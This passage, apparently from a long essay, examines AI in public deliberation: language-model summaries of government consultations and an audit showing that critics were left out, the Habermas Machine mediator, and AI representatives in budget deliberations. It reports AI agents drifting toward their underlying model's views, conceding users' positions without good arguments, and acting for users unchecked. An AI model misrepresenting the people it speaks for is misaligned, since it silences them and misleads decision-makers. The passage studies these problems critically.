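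There is some evidence that people prefer the results. In a randomised trial with a nationally representative sample, participants felt that a method from this line of research represented their concerns better than Polis's own summary did (Venkat, 2024, *The Efficacy of Different Analysis Algorithms for Summarizing Online Deliberations*).

But if fifteen minority statements that are harmless in a summary of opinion became rules in a constitution, they would apply to every user, including those who voted against them. A developer could use group-aware consensus for rules that apply to everyone and proportional selection for optional settings. The remaining disputes would suit a citizens' assembly, whose members would at least hear each other's reasons.

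More recent work tries to improve the rules themselves. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) derives principles from people's reasons and values, and assesses a constitution partly by whether its principles contradict each other and whether an AI system could act on them. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes that citizens repeatedly draft, test and revise a constitution, though it warns that a constitution that changes too easily stops working. Repeated rounds would address a weakness of the 2023 experiment, in which participants wrote rules without seeing any examples of a model's behavior. If they had seen the public's model claim to be learning continuously, they could have reworded the rule about learning from mistakes or voted to put honesty first.

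## What is lost when AI summarises what the public said?

Polis users vote on short statements, and software can count the votes. Governments more often ask for written comments, and somebody has to condense them before a minister can read them. If the summary leaves out a group of critics, an official who reads nothing else is in an epistemic bubble, even though the critics took part.

### Why governments use language models to read comments

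Governments use AI to summarise public submissions mainly because there are so many to read. The OECD's *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking* mentions a French national consultation in 2019 that drew 1.9 million online submissions. The British government runs about 500 consultations a year, and PublicTechnology's *AI tool for collating consultation responses shows well in first major test* (2025) cites an official estimate that staff spend around 75,000 days analysing them.

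The OECD chapter is part of a review by the OECD and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, of 50 uses of AI in citizen participation from 22 countries. In one case, the city council in Cambridge, England, used an AI tool to analyse residents' comments on design rules for new building. The council's own consultation team estimated that the tool saved about 50% of the analysis time. The OECD cautions that its findings may not apply to other cases.

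British civil servants have built a tool called Consult, which lists themes for each consultation question and matches responses to them. For a review of the water industry, it sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240, according to Think Digital Partners' *Government built AI Consult saves thousands of staff days* (2025). Experts then spent 22 hours checking the results, or about 1.6 seconds per response. *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* reports that the median check took 23 seconds in an earlier Scottish trial. At that pace, checking 50,000 responses would take about 320 hours, so the experts on the water review can't have checked each one with the same care.

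Consult seems to sort responses about as well as people do. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* scores its agreement with human reviewers at 0.79 and 0.82, where 1 is perfect, and the reviewers' agreement with each other at 0.74. But in the Scottish trial, the evaluators found it reassuring that the tool's errors hardly changed the overall ranking of themes. If 20 of the 2,000 respondents had made an unusual point and the tool had misfiled all 20, the ranking would probably have looked the same.

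### Canada's AI consultation

In October 2025 Canada's ministry for innovation and industry (ISED) asked the public for advice on a new national AI strategy, and 11,383 respondents gave more than 64,600 answers to its 26 questions. According to ISED's *Engagements on Canada’s Next AI Strategy* (2026), models from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sorted the answers into themes. Staff reviewed the work at several stages and aimed for at least 90% accuracy in the sorting. They then wrote the report partly by paraphrasing or copying the models' output. ISED called the result "thorough, unbiased reporting in record time".

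The report briefly summarises each of eight topics. The six-sentence summary on safe AI and public trust covers independent audits, bias, privacy and job losses, and its last sentence is about the many respondents who "expressed strong skepticism toward generative AI" and wanted strict regulation. ISED also published the responses, so outsiders could compare them with the summaries.

Mahajan (2026), in *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation*, did this for two topics: education and skills, and safe AI and public trust. Mahajan joined each person's answers on a topic into one text and removed texts that were very short, in French, duplicated or off-topic. This left 2,496 responses on education and 2,757 on trust.

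Mahajan then used an AI model to turn each response, and each of the six sentences in the official summary, into an *embedding*, a list of 3,072 numbers that represents what a text is about. The usual way to compare two embeddings is *cosine similarity*, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and around 0 if they are unrelated. A response's *coverage score* is its highest similarity to any sentence in the summary:

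c(i) = max over j of cos(eᵢ, sⱼ)

Here eᵢ is the embedding of response i and sⱼ is the embedding of summary sentence j. If a response has similarities of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6 to the six sentences, its coverage score is 0.6, the highest of the six. Mahajan classed respondents as excluded if their score was more than one standard deviation below the topic's average. The cutoff was 0.39 for education and 0.42 for trust.

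To get a baseline, Mahajan picked six responses at random, treated them as the summary, and recalculated everyone's coverage. Mahajan repeated this 2,000 times.

| Result, according to Mahajan | Education and skills | Safe AI and public trust |
|---|---|---|
| Average coverage by the official summary | 0.514 | 0.533 |
| Average coverage by six random responses | 0.565 | 0.579 |
| Shortfall of the official summary | 9.1% | 8.0% |
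| Respondents classed as excluded | 421 (16.9%) | 422 (15.3%) |

The exclusion rates mostly follow from defining exclusion as a score more than one standard deviation below the average. In any set of scores that follows a bell curve, 15.9% fall that low. If ISED had written a much better summary that raised every score by 0.2, the cutoff would also have risen by 0.2, and the same people would have counted as excluded. Which people fell below the cutoff, and how the summaries compared with the random responses, are better evidence.

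### Which views fell below the cutoff

Mahajan grouped similar responses together and had a language model name each group after reading ten typical examples.

| Group of responses | Topic | Responses | Share excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distrust in technology and oversight | Trust | 193 | 88.1% |
| Critique of educational technology | Education | 173 | 78.6% |
| Trust through transparency and regulation | Trust | 251 | 50.2% |
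| Opposition to AI in society | Education | 387 | 40.3% |
| Holistic education and community engagement | Education | 304 | 34.5% |
| Rejection of AI and its implications | Trust | 321 | 33.0% |
| Scepticism towards AI in education | Education | 304 | 0.7% |
| Workforce skills for the digital economy | Education | 335 | 0.0% |
| Building public trust in AI | Trust | 503 | 0.0% |

The top six groups in the table contain about 95% of the people classed as excluded. Many in the group on educational technology objected to companies exploiting pupils' data or gaining control of what happens in classrooms. The group with the highest rate doubted that anyone could hold technology companies accountable. The official summary mentions sceptics but describes them as demanding strict regulation, which is different from thinking regulation won't work. A ministry designing AI oversight would want to know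 how many people expect it to fail.

Many critics of AI scored above the cutoff, so the summaries did not simply leave critics out. People sceptical of AI in education were almost all above it. In the trust topic, Mahajan's figures allow for at most about ten excluded people among the 415 responses sceptical that AI is trustworthy. Yet half of the group that wanted transparency and regulation fell below the cutoff, although the summary's first sentence is about transparency, accountability and governance. If the score reliably measured whether a summary includes someone's view, this group should have scored well.

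The consultation's questions may explain part of the pattern. ISED asked how Canada could build public trust in AI and what skills a digital economy requires. People who wanted less AI had to reject the questions, and a summary organised around answers has no obvious place for their objections. Human analysts working from the same questions might have had the same difficulty.

### How far to trust the audit

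The comparison with random sets is weaker evidence against the official summaries than the reported odds suggest. The summaries scored about 2.1 standard deviations below the average random set. If the random sets follow a bell curve, roughly one in 50 would do as badly. Mahajan reports odds of less than one in 1,000, which is hard to reconcile with the spread given in the paper. On another measure, which compares the six sentences with the whole range of responses, the summaries were 1.6 and 0.8 standard deviations worse than the random average, gaps that could easily be due to chance.

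The comparison also favours the random responses. Each one was a person's full answers to up to three questions, while the official summary was six sentences in the language of government. Answers to the same questions in everyday language will tend to resemble each other for reasons unrelated to people's opinions. Six random responses also wouldn't make a usable summary, since three might be about teachers' jobs and none about privacy. Mahajan acknowledges this and uses the baseline only as a diagnostic.

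Similar texts can also disagree. "Schools should teach children to use AI" and "Schools should never teach children to use AI" would probably have similar embeddings, so a summary could contradict what people said and still appear to cover it. The score can also understate coverage. In Mahajan's example, a respondent writes that AI will destroy the teaching profession. A summary that mentions "job displacement" includes this point in general terms, but may score only moderately. Mahajan therefore treats a low score as a reason to investigate, which seems right.

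Mahajan repeated the analysis with two other embedding models, and the same groups did worst. The results for individuals were less consistent. The new models matched the original on whether a person was excluded in 86% to 91% of cases. But only about 16% of people were excluded, so at 86% agreement, only a little over half of those excluded under one model would also be excluded under the other, assuming similar numbers were excluded under each. The audit also can't show whether French speakers fared worse, because Mahajan dropped 154 responses for being in French.

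The most important missing comparison is with a summary written by people. Mahajan attributes the gaps to the way language models summarise, but ISED's staff chose the questions, reviewed the sorting and helped to write the text. If experienced analysts wrote six sentences from the same responses and covered the critics better, that would be good evidence that the AI caused the gaps.

### Short answers and official language

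Mahajan also found that the shortest fifth of responses scored 0.039 lower on education and 0.037 lower on trust than comparable longer ones. These differences are far too small to explain why the critics of educational technology scored 0.19 below the average. Responses with many assertive words, such as "must" and "essential", scored 0.023 to 0.025 higher.

People who are used to writing to governments may therefore have an advantage. But a short response also gives an embedding model less information, so it could score low even when the summary includes its only point. Researchers could test this by cutting long responses in half and scoring them again.

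People who fell below the cutoff on one topic also tended to fall below it on the other. Of the 2,392 who answered both, 154 were below it each time, compared with about 54 if the two results had been unrelated. Mahajan suggests that some citizens may be "structurally invisible" to AI because of how they write. A simpler explanation for some of these people is that a person who rejects AI in schools will probably reject it elsewhere.

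### Other evidence that summaries lose minority views

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested summaries under more controlled conditions. The researchers collected 3,000 opinions from Americans on ten questions and had 18 language models summarise them. They also asked 4,500 other people to each write an opinion and rate a summary, then trained a small model to predict such ratings.

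To study minority views, the researchers asked 1,000 people about tariffs and another 1,000 about how AI had changed their lives. The summaries scored lower on representing people who thought most Americans disagreed with them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap was up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. For comparison, the best and worst of the 18 models differed by about 0.07 in overall score.

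The researchers then used software to identify opinions that were unusual in content, and found average gaps of 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. Fewer than 10% of the people in either minority were also in the other. Some people who felt alone in their opinion had written something fairly common, while one person with an unusual answer, about using AI to help ferment kombucha, didn't feel like a minority. In randomly chosen groups of the same size, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002.

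This is better evidence that AI summaries tend to neglect minority views than the Canadian audit, because the researchers based the scores on people's own judgments and had a proper control. But the trained model's predictions correlated only moderately with people's ratings (about 0.48). The language models also date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

The order in which people speak could also matter. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) warns that language models can under-represent speakers in a debate based on when they spoke, regardless of what they said. The study of the 18 models found no meaningful effect of order, so the problem may depend on the kind of text.

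Summaries can also hide disagreement among the people whose views they include. Canada's ministry asked a task force of 28 experts for advice, used the same AI process to summarise their 32 reports, and published the originals. Geist (2026), in *An Illusion of Consensus*, compared the summary with the reports. Some experts wanted regulation quickly and others warned that broad rules would slow companies down, but the official summary presented trust and safety as a goal everyone shared. Geist relied partly on summaries by ChatGPT and Perplexity, which may contain errors, but the ministry's text on this topic does describe "widespread support" for safeguards and streamlined regulation without mentioning any opposition.

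Some of what the public has to say may soon be lost before a government receives any comments. *DOCKET* (2026) compared comments that people had sent to US regulators with comments written by language models. In the AI comments, about 60% of the points were about procedure and only 0.8% were about personal experience. In the human comments, 16% were about procedure. If many people let a chatbot write for them, even a perfect summary will leave out what happened to them.

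### Keeping dissent in the summary

The easiest remedy is to publish how many people held each view. ISED's report doesn't do this, although its models had already sorted the answers by theme. BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada’s AI consultation* filled part of the gap by counting keywords. Words about economic benefits appeared in 35.6% of entries and words about harms in 34.6%. Keywords are a crude measure, since someone who writes "privacy" may be worried about it or may think the law already protects it. But readers can see from the count that the two concerns were about equally common, which they couldn't learn from the official report.

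Governments can also look for unusual points separately, so that these don't have to compete with the main themes. The British transport department's tool extracts "golden insights" as well as a list of themes, according to the UK government's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool CAT evaluation*. *When Models Disagree* (2026) proposes running several models on the same comments and examining the comments on which they differ. Having staff read those comments would be a better use of 22 hours than having them skim every comment.

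A summary should also quote people who disagree with its main conclusions and link each claim to the original comments. *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) tested a tool that links claims to comments from council meetings in Ann Arbor and Seattle. After using it, 46% of the 72 participants agreed that local government heard their voice, up from 28%. They became no more likely to believe that comments influence council decisions, and an accurate summary alone is no reason to believe this.

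Mahajan has released an open-source tool that shows officials which groups a draft summary covers poorly, so they can revise it before publication. The tool would be useful as a warning system, but if officials treated its coverage score as a target, they could raise it by adding the critics' words without their argument.

Respondents are the best judges of whether a summary includes their point. Mahajan's tool can produce pages for them to check this, but they shouldn't have to rely on a similarity score for the answer. A ministry could send the draft to 200 randomly chosen respondents and another 200 from the groups with the lowest coverage, and ask each what is missing. There is some evidence that such feedback helps. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind system that drafts a joint statement from a group's opinions. The system's first drafts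 gave minority views roughly proportional weight. After participants criticised these drafts, the system gave those views more than their share.

Officials should repeat the check each time they shorten the text. On its web page *Engagements on Canada’s next AI strategy*, ISED condensed the findings on safety and trust to three bullet points and left out the sentence about strong scepticism.

All of these checks require access to the original responses. Scassa, in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, points out that people put their own spin on summaries too, and that outsiders could criticise this one only because ISED had published its data so quickly. But Scassa also reports that a group of civil society organisations and individuals boycotted the consultation over its short deadline, the slant of its survey and the make-up of the task force, and set up a rival People's Consultation on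 AI. Their views were never in ISED's data, so even a perfect audit of the summary would not have revealed that they were missing.

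## Can AI mediators and AI representatives stand in for people?

An AI summary condenses what people have said. An AI mediator writes a position for them to agree on, and an AI representative joins the discussion in a person's place. Either could make deliberation much less demanding, because organisers would need fewer facilitators and members of the public would spend less time on it.

### How the Habermas Machine works

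Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, the best-known AI mediator, is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it with 5,734 adults in the UK in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024).

Each member of a group of about five privately writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and the members never speak to each other. A language model then drafts perhaps 32 joint statements. A second model, which the researchers trained on how people had ranked earlier statements, predicts from each member's opinion how that person would rank the drafts. The software counts these predicted rankings as votes, using a rule that prevents several nearly identical drafts from splitting the vote and letting a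 less popular one win.

The members then rank the leading drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner. The system produces new drafts that take account of the criticisms, and the members vote again. Each question takes about 15 minutes. When the researchers removed parts of the system to see which mattered, the simulated election contributed most to people's approval, according to the team's follow-up paper, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*

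### What the experiments found

Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators in 75 groups of six, with one member of each group acting as the mediator. These mediators had some training and could earn a bonus, but they weren't professionals. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. Its statements were about 20 words longer on average, but members still agreed with them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising the opinions fairly or including the minority's view.

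The groups also became less divided. The researchers measured this as the difference between the percentages of members on each side of a question, so in a group of five, a three-to-two split scored 20 and a four-to-one split scored 60. The average score rose by about 8 points, equivalent to one person switching from the minority to the majority in every five discussions.

Groups whose members only read and rated each other's opinions did not move closer together, which suggests the joint statement matters. But when members preferred the human mediator's statement to the machine's, their views converged by a similar amount, so the procedure may account for more of the convergence than the AI does.

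The researchers also held a virtual assembly with 200 people who matched the UK population on age, gender, ethnicity, class and region. It met for three one-hour sessions in 2023, without expert witnesses. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit didn't change. The researchers found no sign that slanted statements had caused the shifts. They surveyed people straight after the discussions, so nobody knows whether the changes lasted longer than those in Dallas.

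### Objections to a single statement

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises several objections to the Habermas Machine. Volpe argues that Habermas himself didn't think deliberation should aim at consensus. Palomo Hernández points out that the designers' technical choices reflect a view of what deliberation is for. For example, in an earlier version of the system, the designers tried one rule that gave everyone's satisfaction equal weight and another that counted only the satisfaction of the most dissatisfied member. Both rules could be called fair, but they can lead to different statements, and the participants had no say in which one the system used.

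Tessler and colleagues reply that a joint statement can describe a disagreement in terms both sides accept, so it doesn't have to express a single view. That answers part of Volpe's objection, provided the system does produce such statements when people disagree.

People who never meet also can't build trust. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should support the human relationships in deliberation, and the DeepMind team accepts that private mediation loses some of them. This is a serious loss if the aim is to weaken an echo chamber, because a well-written paragraph could not have changed Derek Black's views the way two years of dinners did.

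Nobody has shown that the method works for large groups either. The DeepMind team worries that a statement for a thousand people would be bland. The team suggests seating them at 100 virtual tables of ten, finding a statement for each table, then combining the tables in clusters of ten and then combining the clusters. A view that 2% of people hold would be spread over about 18 of the tables, and nearly everyone who held it would be outnumbered nine to one, so it could easily disappear in the first round. Seating people who share a minority view together would help, but the organisers would first have to identify these people.

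*Generative social choice* produces several statements instead of one. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) reduced written opinions from 100 people to five statements. Since each statement should represent 20 people, the method aims to avoid a result where 20 people all agree with some possible statement but none of them agrees with any of the five. In outline, a language model writes a statement that many people would support, the software sets aside 20 of its supporters, and the model writes the next statement for those who remain. Because the model can write new statements, it may find common ground that no participant had put into words. However, the statements represent people only as well as the model predicts what they will support. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025) reports that writing good statements is considerably harder for the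 model than judging whether someone would agree with them.

*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) would rule out both methods. It argues that AI should find agreement among positions people have written and should never write the consensus itself. That seems too strict where participants can reject the draft, as they could in the DeepMind experiments. The rule is better suited to large groups, where most people would never read the drafts and the software's predictions would replace their votes.

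### Sending an agent instead

AI mediators still need people to write opinions and return to vote. An AI representative reduces this work by interviewing a person and then arguing for that person's views. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes early attempts to create one AI politician for everybody, including SAM in New Zealand and an "AI Mayor" in Japan, which drew press coverage but few votes. In the newer proposal, called augmented democracy, each citizen controls their own agent.

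*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website that works this way. Each user's agent interviews them and stores what it learns. It can then join new deliberations on a schedule without asking the user. The agents propose and rank joint statements, and users can edit anything their agents have written. By May 2026 the site had 159 agents, which had submitted 2,404 opinions.

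Only 8 of the 91 people whose agents ran on the site's own software had ever revised one of their agent's opinions. The others may have been satisfied, or they may never have looked; the figures don't show which. A politician who misrepresents people eventually faces an election, but an agent that misrepresents its user on a website may never be corrected. Low and colleagues also point out that a correction changes only what the agent does in future. The user has to find and fix the old opinions one by one, so people with the most active agents have the most to fix.

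### Three ways to divide a budget

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of AI representatives on AI safety policy. Most of the team works at Google DeepMind. The task was to divide a budget among four priorities on a topic such as deepfakes, cybersecurity or biological research. When the topic was the economy, for example, the priorities were growth, laws protecting human jobs, higher taxes on AI companies, and a universal basic income.

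The representative explains the priorities, asks how the person would divide the money, and then asks two follow-up questions. It then joins a group chat with other agents for three rounds, and each agent sends one message per round. A separate AI system, the Policy Writer, drafts a budget and revises it during the discussion. The representative must attribute opinions to the person it speaks for and may not invent any. It can say that the person would probably accept a compromise but can't accept one itself. If the discussion disproves one of the person's reasons, it may argue for something different.

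In the experiment, 746 Americans tried three processes in random order, each on a different topic.

- In *direct discussion*, the person joined the chat with four AI agents playing other members of the public.
- With a *representative*, an agent interviewed the person and took part in the chat on their behalf.
- With a *single AI*, the Policy Writer interviewed the person, read four interviews with simulated people and wrote the budget alone.

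When participants compared the three methods at the end, direct discussion averaged 7.6 out of 10, representatives 6.9 and the single AI 6.1. Participants generally agreed that their agent had represented them accurately, but some were less happy, including one who wrote that the agent had been "steamrolled". This may be partly because the researchers told the agents to keep most messages to 5–15 words. A representative usually had fewer than 50 words in total to make its case.

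The paper's headline result is that representatives recovered 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct discussion. This figure comes from one questionnaire, on which representatives scored 0.26 standard deviations above the single AI and direct discussion scored 0.38 above it (0.26/0.38 = 68%). The same calculation gives lower figures for the study's other two measures of satisfaction.

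| Measure, according to Anthis and colleagues | Representative's lead over single AI | Direct discussion's lead over single AI | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction questionnaire after each process | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
| Comparison of all three at the end | 0.33 | 0.57 | 58% |
| Satisfaction ratings during each process | 0.08 | 0.20 | 40% |
| Fairness questionnaire | 0.25 | 0.30 | 82% |

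Representatives closed roughly two-fifths to two-thirds of the gap in satisfaction. They did better on fairness, where the difference between representatives and direct discussion was small enough to be due to chance.

The top end of the comparison, "direct discussion", was a conversation with AI agents, and no participant deliberated with another human. Participants split evenly when asked to compare representatives with a discussion among humans, but they were imagining the human discussion. The study therefore can't show how much of the value of a citizens' assembly a representative would keep, or whether five real people who disagree would all accept what their agents had agreed.

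Low and colleagues mention a stricter standard from earlier research, that agents should reach the same result as the people they represent would have reached. An organiser could test this by having groups of five people discuss a budget, having their agents do the same, and comparing the resulting budgets. Half the groups should see the agents' budget before their own discussion and half after, in case seeing it changes what they want.

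### Whose agent wins the argument?

Anthis and colleagues also ran 5,947 deliberations in which AI systems played both the people and their representatives. Because no humans took part, the researchers could vary the instructions to each agent and measure the effect on the budget.

They measured influence by the similarity between the budget a person wanted and the budget the group adopted. The similarity is 100 minus half the sum of the differences between the two budgets. For example, if someone wants to divide the money 40/30/20/10 and the group settles on 25/25/25/25, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15. These add up to 40, so the similarity is 100 minus 20, or 80.

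A high score is therefore easy to get without any influence. In a parallel run of 6,000 deliberations that used only Google's Gemini models, simulated people scored 75.0 on average with their own group's budget and 68.8 with budgets from groups they hadn't been in. Having a representative in the discussion added about 6 points.

Agents had more influence when they wrote longer messages, cooperated less, stated exact percentages or spoke later in each round. Arguing more analytically made no difference. Of the five models in the main experiment, agents running on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those running on Mistral Large had the least.

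Each of these effects is small, but a skilled user could combine them. In the Gemini run, lengthening messages from 5 to 100 words added about 3.4 points, switching from the most to the least cooperative setting added about 3.1, and stating percentages added about 2.5. If these effects are additive, the best instructions yield about 9 points more than the worst, which is more than the average benefit of being represented at all.

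Text-only agents with aliases remove some of the advantages that high-status people have in human groups, but skill at instructing an agent could become a new advantage. Someone who has used AI agents at work for a year will probably know to tell theirs to be stubborn and write long messages with numbers in them, while someone who has never used one may tell it to be polite and brief. Other participants would have no way of noticing this advantage.

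People have a reason to want stubborn agents, since participants whose agents were less cooperative liked being represented more, relative to speaking for themselves. Companies that sold representatives would therefore have a reason to make them aggressive, but if everyone had an aggressive agent, nobody would gain. An organiser can prevent some of this by limiting the length of messages, changing the speaking order every round and giving everyone the same model, although agents that share a model also tend to express similar opinions.

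### Agents that drift towards their model

In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (2024), Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues had language models play 40 Republicans and 40 Democrats and debate guns, racism, climate change and immigration. To find out what the model tended to say without a political role, they added an agent whose only instruction was that it was an American. During debates, the partisans moved towards that agent's position, even when the agent wasn't taking part.

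When two Republican agents talked to each other, they became more moderate, whereas in Sunstein's account of group polarisation, like-minded people become more extreme. To confirm that the model caused this, the researchers retrained one on answers from a single political perspective, and agents with unchanged life stories shifted towards that perspective.

Those models are now very old, but later researchers have found related problems. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), Republican agents consistently moved towards Democratic positions, while Democratic agents mostly stayed where they were. An agent that did this while representing a Republican would concede part of that person's position even if no one had made a good argument against it.

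Newer agents may also have less disagreement to resolve, because they start with similar opinions. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) reviews 1,980 discussions among groups of five agents on 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies. The agents were as respectful as people and gave reasons as well as people did, but they began with about a third of the diversity of opinion in the human assemblies. Human members' opinions converged as they deliberated, while the agents' opinions diverged. Giving the agents different personas didn't make them behave like the human groups.

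Flechtner also measured whether a group reasons consistently, by comparing how far each pair of members agree about the arguments with how far they agree about the policies. If two people share all the same concerns about a climate tax but rank the policies in opposite orders, at least one of them probably hasn't connected their concerns to their ranking. Human assemblies usually improve on this measure. The agents improved only slightly, and more on practical questions than on ethical ones.

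These agents weren't speaking for particular people, and a good interview might solve part of the problem. On Habermolt, agents wrote more varied opinions after interviewing their users about the topic than they did from memory. The average similarity between opinions in the same deliberation was 0.649 after an interview and 0.745 without one, on a scale where 1 means the same content. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same phrase. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Longer user profiles didn't help, which suggests that asking about the topic matters more than collecting general information about the person.

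Discussion between agents can also lose information. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave agents different facts about a contested issue and checked which facts still appeared in their messages after three rounds. In the worst case, with agents running on GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, about 72% of the important facts had disappeared. Agents running on Gemini 3 lost 23% to 38% and those on Qwen 3.5 lost 22% to 30%, so newer models seem to do better. The measure is also harsh, because it counts a fact as lost if no agent repeats it in the last round. People in meetings don't keep repeating every fact either, and the researchers had no human groups for comparison. Still, the loss matters if a nurse tells her agent about a specific failure in a medical chatbot and the final policy includes only a general statement that patients need protection.

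The result resembles an epistemic bubble more than an echo chamber, because the agents may stop voicing outside views but don't distrust them. The bubble could be very large, since a few companies supply the models. If a thousand human delegates misrepresent the people they speak for, many of their mistakes will cancel out, but a thousand agents running on one model could all be biased in the same direction, and adding more agents wouldn't correct that. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) explains that models overproduce what is common in their training data and that safety training often narrows their range further. Minority views would therefore disappear first.

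### Simulated publics

Having a model simulate the public without interviewing anyone costs even less, but it can produce agreement too easily. Anthis and colleagues' first experiment used simulated people and ran 1,000 discussions about rules for large groups of AI agents. The representatives agreed so fast that every discussion ended at the earliest possible round. The researchers then switched to budgets because they wanted a task on which people would keep disagreeing.

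*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compares a simulated public with the real one in South Korea's 2017 deliberative poll on whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. The researchers built agents from the survey records of real respondents and put them through the same process. The agents failed to reproduce the real panel's opinions even before the deliberation began, and they gave too little weight to other participants' arguments. Adding personal detail may not fix this, since *More Is Not More* (2026) reports that richer descriptions of simulated people soon stop making their opinions more diverse.

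Simulations could still help an organiser find a confusing question before 500 people answer it. But a company that consulted only simulated people would be relying on its own model, or a competitor's, to predict what the public thinks. No member of the public would have taken part, and people whose views the model got wrong wouldn't know to complain.

### People who don't change their minds, or don't come

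AI representatives may also keep people out of the discussion that changes their minds. In the Anthis experiment, participants' own budgets changed by an average of 13.9 percentage points when an agent spoke for them and 15.4 when they spoke for themselves. The small difference seems encouraging, though some of the change may come from people dividing 100 points inconsistently. Budgets also changed after the single AI process, which had no discussion, and the experiment had no group that simply answered the same question twice.

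The participants were also there throughout, answering questions about how satisfied they were. Someone whose agent joins twenty deliberations a week won't follow them all. Low and colleagues note that the human is absent for most of the activity on Habermolt. The agents might then find a compromise that none of their users understands or has any reason to support. Sending each user the best argument against their position, and asking whether it changes their mind, would take a few minutes and keep some of the benefit.

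Anthis and colleagues think AI representatives would be most useful where the public can't take part directly, for example because the subject is highly technical or a company can't share private information. An agent could read a confidential safety test and argue for its user without revealing the results. This would bring the public's values into decisions that now exclude them completely. But the user couldn't check whether the agent had drawn the right conclusion, so an independent reviewer would have to inspect a sample of the discussions.

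Some people won't want AI involved in deliberation. In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) described deliberative events to 1,850 Germans and randomly varied whether a human or an AI system did jobs such as summarising and moderating. People were less interested in taking part when AI did the job, but the average drop was small, about 0.15 standard deviations, and didn't apply to every task. For example, people minded AI fact-checking less than AI summaries.

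The drop was larger among people who thought AI was risky. With other attitudes held equal, it was 0.47 points for people one standard deviation above average in their concern about AI and 0.13 points for those one standard deviation below. The respondents were reacting to descriptions, and some might change their minds after taking part, as the participants who preferred the Habermas Machine's statements perhaps did. But people have to decide whether to accept an invitation before they can try the process.

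If the people most worried about AI avoid consultations that use AI mediators or representatives, a consultation on AI safety would lose their views on how much risk to accept. For most other subjects, their absence would be a modest recruitment problem. Organisers could offer a human-run alternative and include attitudes to AI in their quotas.

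## What have AI companies done with public input?

AI companies have asked well over 100,000 people for their views on AI since 2023, but it's hard to find a decision that a company changed because of the answers. The number of participants or adopted proposals is weak evidence of how much influence the public had, since a company may already have planned the same changes.

It is more useful to ask what the company would have done without public input, who chose the questions, who could reject the answers, and whether the company gave reasons for its decision. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) makes a similar distinction between aligning a model with people's preferences and giving people collective control. Control depends on who takes part at which stage, which design decisions are open to them, and how their input affects the outcome.

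Outsiders rarely know a company's plans, so they can seldom tell what it would have done without public input. To help them, a company could give an auditor a sealed list of planned changes before it consulted anyone. If the public then asked for ten changes and seven were already on the list, the consultation could account for at most three.

### How much power has moved?

In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) offer a scale for the question of who can refuse. They based it on the levels of autonomy used for self-driving cars, and they illustrate it with rules on how far an AI system may try to persuade people. Two of them worked at Meta, one of the companies they grade.

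| Level | What the democratic process does | Example: rules on AI persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing; the company decides alone | The company writes the rules |
| L1 | Informs the company's decision | Participants make recommendations, and the company interprets them as it likes |
| L2 | Produces a complete decision that takes effect by default | Participants write rules, which the company can change or veto only by a procedure fixed in advance |
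| L3 | Produces a binding decision | The company must apply the rules unless a procedure agreed in advance finds them infeasible |
| L4 | Starts automatically under set conditions, with binding results | Plans to deploy a new model trigger a new process |
| L5 | Also decides when and how to hold such processes | Public institutions control when and how to revise the rules |

The step from L1 to L2 is the most important one for AI companies now. At L2, a company has to state its grounds for refusing ideas before it knows what people want, whereas at L1 it can read the results first and then decide which ideas it likes.

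The levels measure only power. Ovadya and colleagues judge separately whether a process was representative, informed and deliberative, because a company that binds itself to a poor process may end up with a poor decision. The scale is also coarse at the bottom, since a company that adopts one minor suggestion and one that adopts nearly everything are both at L1 if neither committed beforehand.

### OpenAI's survey on the Model Spec

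OpenAI began in 2023 with Democratic Inputs to AI, a programme that paid outside teams to design and test ways of consulting the public. It funded ten teams across 12 countries, according to *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026), and the grants didn't commit OpenAI to any result. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey that covers this programme alongside work by Anthropic and Google DeepMind, concludes that the big companies have clearly explored democratic approaches but don't seem to have adopted them meaningfully.

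OpenAI next ran pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules for the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025) reports that early insights "directly informed some modifications". To check this, an outsider would need a list of the modifications and the comments behind each one.

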